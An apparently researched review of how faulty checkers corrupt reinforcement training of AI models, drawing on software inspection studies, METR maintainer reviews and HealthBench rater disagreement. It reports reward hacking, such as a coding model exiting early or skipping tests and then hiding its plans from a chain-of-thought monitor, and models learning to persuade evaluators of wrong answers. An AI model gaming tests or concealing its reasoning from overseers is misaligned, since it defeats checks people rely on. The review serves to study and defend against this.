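Some results contradict even the simple formula, which predicts that a model trained on completely random rewards will learn nothing because the gap is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthened useful habits the model already had. Another is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. Until researchers settle why the scores rose, a rising score on an old test is poor evidence that a checker works.

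Researchers also disagree about what to improve in a checker. Rad and colleagues' analysis supports making the gap as large as possible, which treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi attribute to Plesner and colleagues the advice to avoid false accepts above all, but Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments can't isolate a general trade-off between the two kinds of error. Egashira's results suggest that false accepts deserve more attention when the model can learn to produce them.

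The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. None trained a model on long tasks in which it acts on its own, such as changing a large program.

### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines whether developers can tell from the training data that a model is exploiting their checker. It assumes a checker that never changes and never rejects a right answer, so its only errors are accepting wrong answers.

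A model's reward can rise during training while fewer of its attempts are correct. Suppose the share of attempts that pass grows from 50% to 60%, while the share of those passes that are wrong grows from 20% to 40%. Correct attempts then fall from 40% of the total to 36%. Moya and colleagues derived that correctness falls exactly when the loss from the shift towards wrong answers outweighs the gain from the higher pass rate. They also found a feedback loop in which wrong answers, as they make up more of the passing attempts, have more influence on the next update and can become more common still.

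Their main result is that no alarm based only on the record of training can go off more often when some of the answers a checker accepts are wrong than when all of them are right. This holds even if the record includes every task, attempt and verdict, and all the model's internal calculations. The same checker gives the same verdicts in both situations, so the model receives the same rewards, training proceeds in the same way, and the two records follow the same pattern.

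A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the record which ones. Any automatic correction that makes one group of accepted answers rarer could therefore be making right answers rarer. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer right ones.

This result is about guarantees, and it assumes that only the checker's verdicts provide information about which answers are right. A person who reads the attempts and knows what sorting is can see that an empty list is wrong, but she is using knowledge that isn't in the record. The proof allows that such reading can help, and that a suspicious pattern in the record can be a useful hint. It does rule out relying on the reward curve, however closely a developer watches it.

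Moya and colleagues therefore propose audits, in which somebody determines whether each answer in a sample of accepted answers is correct, and the training algorithm uses these labels to correct its updates. They tested this on small simulated problems and on a language model. In the language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and adding audits reversed the decline in correctness. The method works only if the correction outweighs the checker's reward for wrong answers and the labels come from a source that has more information about the task than the checker.

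## Which methods find specification errors before they do harm?

Engineers who check a requirements document need information from outside it, as auditors of a training checker do, because the programmers and testers who work from the document inherit its mistakes. Researchers have measured how well projects find those mistakes early by having more people read the document, rewriting it in a form that a computer can check, or asking its author about concrete cases.

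### Nine teams with one document

Most inspections follow a process that Michael Fagan of IBM published in 1976. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes how each reviewer first reads the document alone, the reviewers then meet to collect the defects they found, and the author repairs them.

A single team inspecting a document misses most of its defects, so Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai proposed in *N-Fold inspection* (1990) that several teams inspect it separately and a moderator merge their lists. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin measured detection rates by planting a known number of faults in a requirements document and giving it to nine teams. They confirmed that a single inspection finds few of the faults and that additional teams help.

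*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) gives the figures as 35% for one team of three and 78% for nine teams together. It credits them to a later study by Kantorowitz, although Schneider and colleagues also used nine teams of three.

If each team had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault, nine teams together would find 98% of the faults (1 − 0.65⁹). The 2025 paper attributes the shortfall to the inspectors' shared training and method. But the teams would also fall short if some faults were harder to find than others. If each team had a 46% chance of finding each of the easier three-quarters of the faults and a 2% chance of finding each of the rest, one team would find 35% on average and nine would find 79%, close to the measured result. A tenth team would add only about half a percentage point.

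### Giving readers different jobs

Reviewers usually read without a method or with a checklist. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, by Porter, Votta and Victor Basili, tested an alternative in which each reviewer follows a different procedure aimed at one class of fault. For example, one reviewer looks for inconsistent data types while another looks for missing functions. The participants were 48 graduate students in teams of three. According to the 2025 paper, the detection rates were 32.5% without a method, 36.5% with a checklist and 51.5% with assigned procedures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with professionals, almost all the statistical tests gave the same result.

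The meetings contributed little. Votta estimated from 13 industrial inspections that skipping the meeting would lose only about 5% of the defects.

The 2025 paper reports a new experiment on what makes reviewers miss different things. Its 23 students at Ohio State University inspected requirements documents using one of two techniques. Some used a checklist. The others turned the document into a model of the system's states, and a tool ran the model through scenarios so that they could look for wrong behaviour. The researchers then formed teams on paper by merging individual students' lists. The table gives the share of defects that all four members of a team missed:

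| Team of four | Medium-length documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| All used a checklist | 32% | 37% |
| All built a model | 15% | 14% |
| Two of each | 4% | 7% |

Teams in which some students built models and others used checklists did best, even though checklists were much less effective than models. The model builders found more missing and superfluous requirements, while the checklist users found more incorrect ones. Mixing computer science students with electrical engineers made no difference, probably because they had all received the same inspection training and used the same documents.

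The same students appeared in many of the paper teams, so the statistical tests exaggerate how certain the results are. Inspectors also compared each specification with a separate statement of what the stakeholders wanted, and only mismatches between the two counted as defects. A mismatch of this kind destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, where a rule in one document was missing from the next. The experiment can't show whether more readers would notice a need that is missing from both the specification and the statement.

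### What inspection costs

Across 203 inspections at JPL, finding and fixing a defect took about 1.6 hours on average, compared with 5 to 17 hours to fix one found in formal testing. Doolan (1992), in *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method*, calculated that every hour Shell Research spent inspecting requirements saved 30 hours of later work.

Porter and colleagues think such savings are often overstated. Doolan's calculation assumes that every defect inspectors found would otherwise have reached users, but testing would have caught some of them. The JPL comparison assumes that inspections and tests find the same kinds of defect. In one set of more than 100 industrial inspections, 60% of the issues reviewers recorded did not affect how the software behaved.

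Inspections also delay releases. One release of an AT&T telephone switch, with about half a million new or changed lines, could need 1,500 inspections of four or more people each. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one such release from 60 weeks to 70.

Porter and colleagues describe a company where code inspections reduced the number of defects found in testing but did not significantly reduce the number customers reported. Rifkin and Deimel suspected that the company had trained its reviewers to run meetings but not to read programs. They gave one group of about 30 developers a day and a half of training in reading programs, and customer reports of defects in that group's software fell by 90%. Two untrained groups saw no change. Only one group was trained, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

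### Models that a computer can check

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction) that replaces prose requirements with tables. Each table lists the conditions under which an output takes each of its possible values. A tool can then check that the conditions cover every case and that no two hold at once, since the output would then need two different values.

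In 1996, Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues reported using this tool to check the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. It found 17 missing cases and 57 overlaps, although two independent teams had already reviewed the document. People get tired checking hundreds of combinations of conditions, which the tool can check in minutes.

The tool finds such gaps without using any information about aircraft, which also limits what it can find. A table that covers every case without overlaps will pass even if it gives the wrong altitude for arming a weapon.

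Building a model can reveal more, because the person building it has to decide what the prose means. In 1998 Steve Easterbrook, Robyn Lutz and colleagues described three NASA case studies of software that detects and responds to failures aboard spacecraft. They modelled only the critical parts of the requirements and began while the requirements were still changing. For Cassini, the mission to Saturn, the analysts raised 37 issues. Twenty-one were either assumptions that nobody had written down or unusual conditions that the requirements didn't handle properly, and only one was an error in logic.

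Lutz and Mikulski later found the same kinds of omission behind new requirements that arose in flight. Some of those involved events that no analyst would have thought to model, but questions about unusual conditions are likely to uncover some of the others. Easterbrook and colleagues judged that the benefits of modeling outweighed the effort of keeping a model up to date alongside the prose. This is the opinion of people who did the work, as they had no comparable project without a model.

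### Asking the author about concrete cases

People can judge an example more easily than a model, which still requires somebody to understand the notation. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, uses examples to clarify what a programmer wants. The programmer describes a function in ordinary language, and a language model writes several versions of the code and several tests. TiCoder shows the programmer one test at a time and asks whether it should pass. It then discards every version of the code that is inconsistent with the answer.

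TiCoder runs all the tests on all the versions and prefers a test that about half of the versions pass, because either answer then removes about half of them. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", Lahiri gives the example of asking whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. If the programmer says no, TiCoder drops every version that keeps repeats.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the idea on 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Each task had five candidate programs, and participants had to identify the correct one or say that none was correct.

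| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Self-reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs without asking anything | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asked whether each of two tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asked for the expected output of each of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time. Participants who had to supply an output made more mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

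The study's design accounts for part of the benefit. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer programs left to read. They also wrote the task descriptions, so the experiment measured whether participants could apply someone else's stated intention, not whether the questions helped them discover their own.

TiCoder has another limit that matters more for training. It ranks a test lowest when all the candidate programs agree on it, so its questions are unlikely to reveal a misreading of the request that all the programs share.

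### Why independent programs fail together

Engineers of safety-critical systems have long tried to protect against errors by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will rarely be wrong on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this independence assumption in 1986.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

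Their published counts also show that voting would have helped a lot, but far less than if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed about 700 times in a million. If three programs chosen at random voted, at least two would have been wrong about 37 times in a million, which is 19 times better. With independent failures, that would have happened about once in a million.

A later analysis found that some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed the method, objected that the experiment hadn't followed the development rules meant to keep the versions different. Those rules might have reduced the overlap, but they would not have helped with an error in the specification, because all 27 programs would have contained it.

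### Several checkers, or several judges

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who replaces one model grader with a panel of three. Suppose each grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, and the panel decides by majority. If the errors are independent, the panel accepts 10.4% of wrong answers. If instead half of each grader's false accepts come from wrong answers that all three always accept, and the rest are independent, the panel accepts 13.1%.

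The two panels look similar when tested on ordinary answers, but they would behave differently in training. The first panel's errors are random, while most of the second panel's false accepts come from answers that pass every time. Errors of this second kind did the most damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The benefit of voting will probably shrink during training, because an optimizer moves towards whatever passes, whereas Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random.

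Language models share errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Choosing judges from several companies, as many researchers do, therefore only partly solves the problem.

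The inspection results suggest that developers would gain more from using different checking methods than from using different judges. One check could run the code on new inputs, another could compare it with a second solution, and a third could have a model look only for false claims. Nobody seems to have tested this for training checkers the way the 2025 paper tested it for inspectors. However, if an answer must pass every check, each additional check adds its own false rejects.

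### Methods that work for thousands of tasks

A company with 100,000 training tasks can't hold an inspection meeting for each one. It can use the older methods on whatever the tasks share, such as the program that runs the tests and records the result, because a fault there affects every task. A formal model or several rounds of human inspection would be practical for that one program.

Individual tasks need methods that take less work. Automatically checking a specification against examples can catch errors that people miss. Lahiri reports that such checks found five faulty entries in a set of specifications that experts had already labelled, of which three were mislabelled and two were inconsistent. Tasks with formal specifications also suit the techniques that Goldweber and colleagues applied to verified systems, which include altering a specification and proving facts about single cases.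 But Agarwal and colleagues found that attacks by human rivals expose errors that correct examples don't reveal, and that a model approved a quarter of its own wrong specifications.

TiCoder's approach would also transfer if task writers judged sample answers instead of tests. The participants took under five minutes per function. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would take about 8,000 hours, though larger tasks would take longer to judge. A developer could reduce the work by asking only about answers on which two checkers disagree, but this would miss errors that both checkers make.

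Training also produces evidence that a requirements inspector never had, because the model makes many attempts at each task. Pass rates help show where to look for errors, since the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as too strict were concentrated among those that no leading agent solved. Pass rates don't reveal tests that are too weak, so somebody has to read attempts that passed.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model they were training on coding tasks had learned two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program early, before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both exploited faults in the shared testing set-up, which OpenAI could repair once it knew about them. A second model, GPT-4o, read the transcripts and caught 95% of this cheating when it could see the first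 model's written reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

The reasoning was useful because it often included explicit plans to get around the tests. When the researchers made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning. It is therefore safer to use transcripts to find and repair faulty tasks than to train the model against them.

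By the time a shortcut is common enough for someone reading the model's attempts to notice, training has already reinforced it. A developer could reduce the harm by reading attempts from a short trial run, repairing the tasks, and restarting from the model as it was before the trial. This would find common shortcuts but not rare ones, since a shortcut used in 0.01% of attempts has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100.

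## Does the software evidence carry over to training AI on open-ended tasks?

Anyone who audits a checker needs some way of knowing which answers are right. For a research report or a large software change, the only source may be an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. The argument that AI developers will repeat software's trouble with specifications on tasks like these has four premises and a conclusion:

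1. Competent people often write wrong specifications.
2. A checker used in training is a specification.
3. Open-ended tasks are harder to specify than single functions.
4. An optimizer exploits errors that a colleague would have worked around.
5. Training on open-ended tasks will therefore reward behaviour that nobody intended.

Defect counts, accident reports and audits of verified systems support premise 1. Evidence from compilers and repair tools supports premise 4, although language models sometimes fill gaps as a colleague would. Premises 2 and 3 and the step to the conclusion need more examination.

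### Is a checker a specification?

Many software testers would call a test suite an oracle, their word for whatever decides if a program has passed, rather than a specification. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes an oracle as a tool that helps a person decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. It can miss a fault or fail a program that behaved properly. A tester who knows this will investigate a surprising failure before calling it a bug.

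In training, the algorithm updates the model based on each verdict before anyone checks it. Premise 2 therefore holds for training even if it fails for ordinary testing.

The software evidence applies only to behavior that training reinforces. A model may keep good habits that the checker ignores. For example, training with a test suite that doesn't check documentation doesn't teach a model to stop writing it.

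Test suites also specify less than they seem to. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) calculates that a program with a fault affecting one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. It argues that benchmarks should require proofs, because the programs that pass a test suite include every correct one plus some wrong ones. The audits of SWE-bench contradict the claim that every correct program passes, since many of its tests reject correct fixes. A proof doesn't depend on which inputs are tested, but someone still has to state what to prove. Requiring proofs would also leave the correctness of most attempts undecided at present. In the paper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote 382 functions that passed their tests, but could prove only 66 of them correct.

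### Tasks without an oracle

In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, a program that is non-testable because no oracle exists for it or because working out the right output is too difficult to be practical. Some programs are non-testable because people write them to find an answer they don't have, and others because they produce more output than anyone can check. A research report resembles the first kind, and a large software change resembles the second.

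Weyuker suggested that testers write a second program independently and compare results, try simple inputs with known answers, or check that the output is plausible. A tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a forecast of −400°C is wrong whatever tomorrow's weather turns out to be. AI developers use similar methods when they compare several model graders or apply a rubric. But a plausibility check can't separate a correct report from a wrong one that looks just as reasonable.

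Many open-ended tasks also resemble Lehman's E-type programs, which become part of the world they are used in. The quality of a report on a company's prices depends partly on what happens after the company acts on it, which no checker can observe during training.

Single functions can have poor checkers too. Amrollahi and colleagues report that about a third of the solutions that had passed HumanEval's original tests failed an expanded set. But people could write the extra tests because the right output for each input was easy to establish. So Premise 3 is a claim about how hard a checker is to repair.

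The same researchers found no program in their experiment that passed its tests but could then be proved wrong by a model. This is weak evidence that tests are adequate for small functions, because 316 of the 382 programs had no proof either way. For larger tasks, researchers have asked software maintainers to judge the results.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail the maintainers

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the developers' tests on 38% of them. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

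One of the four passing submissions got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that repairing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. The sample was only four submissions, METR's staff judged them, and both projects have unusually high standards.

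In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

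Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Issues seldom state these conventions, but maintainers want patches to follow them, so the tests are too weak in these cases as well.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because the tasks span a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the difference in level robust.

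The comparison was harder on the models than ordinary work would be, because they had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after comments. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. But one attempt is the right comparison for judging a training checker, because reinforcement learning usually rewards an attempt without a reviewer commenting first. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better.

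METR's maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. One in 27 probably underestimates how often the tests reject correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of Verified's tasks as having tests that were too strict, and such tasks should be more common among failures. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and a maintainer might turn down a correct but untidy patch, which would hide the test's error.

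### How far experts agree on a rubric

Maintainers rejected almost a third of patches that their own projects had accepted, which suggests that the experts' standard is inconsistent. The most detailed measurements of such inconsistency come from medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades a model's answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. For part of the set, at least two physicians independently judged whether an answer met a criterion.

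Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance.

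Researchers often report agreement as macro-F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives the formula. For each verdict, "met" and "not met",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the cases where the grader and the reference both give that verdict, FP those where only the grader gives it, and FN those where only the reference does. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for two people who guess "met" at random at the same rate. The newest figures come from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench.

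| Who is compared | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HealthBench: physicians with each other, by theme | 0.57–0.73 |
| HealthBench: GPT-4.1 with physicians | 0.709 |
| *JHealthBench-L*: two physicians, 911 judgements | 0.756 |
| *JHealthBench-L*: physicians on the items shared with HealthBench | 0.728 |
| *JHealthBench-L*: model graders with physicians on the same shared items | 0.667–0.674 |

A model grader can come close to a physician's level of agreement, but that isn't a demanding standard, since even the best human figure is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts an automated grader if it does at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians. That is reasonable for comparing models but gives less protection in training, because a grader can match physicians on ordinary answers and still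 have a weakness that an optimizer will find.

Some of the disagreement looks fixable. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but in only 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed about as often, in 13.4% of cases. The disagreement behind Premise 3 may therefore come more from missing context than from unanswerable questions. But this accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in the physicians' strictness and in the criteria also explain little. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

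### Why the conclusion may not follow

A checker can be incomplete and still be useful, because reinforcement learning needs only a reward that is higher on average for better answers, which is much easier to provide than a definition of correctness. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the patches that pass and one in 27 of those that fail. Then about 95% of the acceptable patches pass the tests, compared with 44% of the unacceptable ones. The difference in average reward is about 0.5, enough for training to make progress if the errors are random.

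However, ranking gets harder as a model improves. Once nearly every attempt passes the tests, test results no longer distinguish a tidy patch from a careless one. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agree about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern arises automatically because the same votes measure both quality and disagreement. A rubric can also rank worse answers above better ones, as seems to have happened in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

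Errors in the checkers may also cancel out. If each task's checker is wrong in its own way, the rewards for bad answers push the model in many directions, and in Li's small model such errors faded. This is a good reason for optimism about tests taken from many software projects, but a weaker one for rubrics, because Mahmoud's two graders made the same kinds of mistake in both fields and at every stage of training. Rubrics also mostly reward what an answer contains. Even in HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, such criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, while 22.5% concerns errors or things to avoid. In Mahmoud's medical run with the strong grader, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

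Developers can also intervene during training by dropping faulty tasks or stopping early. Intervening is more expensive for a team that has already shipped its software. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write them without seeing the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked. Under the weak grader, the training reward did not provide this warning. But the signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks.

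Human preferences can supply some of what rubrics leave out. A person who compares two reports may mark one down for a fault that nobody thought to list. But people can also be misled. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models on human feedback made them better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes, but not better at being right. The evaluators approved wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems.

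### Where training is worse off than software

Software projects correct many specifications after delivery, when users complain. In training, nobody merges the model's patch or acts on its report, so a mistake in the task that a month of use would have revealed can remain there indefinitely.

Training also leaves out the discussion around a specification. OpenAI points out that the issues and pull requests behind coding benchmarks came from collaboration, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The model receives only one side of that exchange and a test based on its outcome. A bad habit learned in training can also affect every task users give the model, whereas a bad specification in software usually damages one product.

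Taken literally, the conclusion that some unintended behaviour will earn reward is almost certainly true, because every audit of training tasks has found checkers that accept wrong answers. A stronger reading is that such behaviour will become more common as training goes on. That also requires the model to produce it often enough compared with good answers, and the checking errors to be similar across many tasks. Rubric training with a weak grader has met both conditions in experiments. Nobody has published a test of this for long software tasks.

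### Predictions

Most faults in checkers for open-ended tasks will probably make them too weak. AT&T's developers blamed missing information far more often than ambiguity, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests but wanted very few that failed. All five graders that Mahmoud and colleagues compared with their panel gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. This was partly because the answers met few of the criteria, which left more chances for undeserved credit. Tests copied from one developer's fix may be too strict instead, since they often demand details of that fix. The prediction would be wrong if experts read random samples of accepted and rejected answers and found wrong verdicts at least as common among the rejected ones.

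The gaps in a specification should cluster in what insiders take for granted, such as a project's conventions, its documentation and the effect of a change on other code. METR's 2025 review fits this prediction, although only four of the submissions it examined had passed their tests. Its 2026 study fits less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing to fix the issue. If most rejected patches in a larger sample failed to do what the issue asked for, the prediction would be wrong.

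The unintended behaviour that grows during training should consist mainly of general habits, such as writing longer answers that mention more topics, and only rarely of tricks that work on one task. This prediction is based on Li's small model and the similarity of grading errors across fields. Researchers could test it by collecting wrong answers that a checker accepted late in training and sorting them by the fault they exploit. If most exploited faults specific to one task, the prediction would be wrong.

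Better graders should help less and less unless the rubrics improve too. In Mahmoud's medical runs, a strong grader removed only a little over half of the quality loss. Adding criteria about false claims and padding should recover more of the loss than improving the grader again. Mahmoud and colleagues list this experiment as a next step. If judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model as often after the criteria were added, missing criteria would not explain the loss.

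Models should improve faster on what the tests measure than on what maintainers want. METR found that the rate at which maintainers accepted models' code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely statistically significant and shrank when METR included only models that were state of the art at release. If the study were repeated with current models and the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance were well below METR's 24 points, that would count against the prediction, unless developers had begun training on maintainers' reviews.

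Giving graders more context should reduce disagreement between experts more than rewording the criteria does. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on about 28% of cases where information was missing, about twice the rate when it wasn't, but nobody has added the information and asked them again. If they still disagreed about as often with the information added, the missing context would not be the cause.
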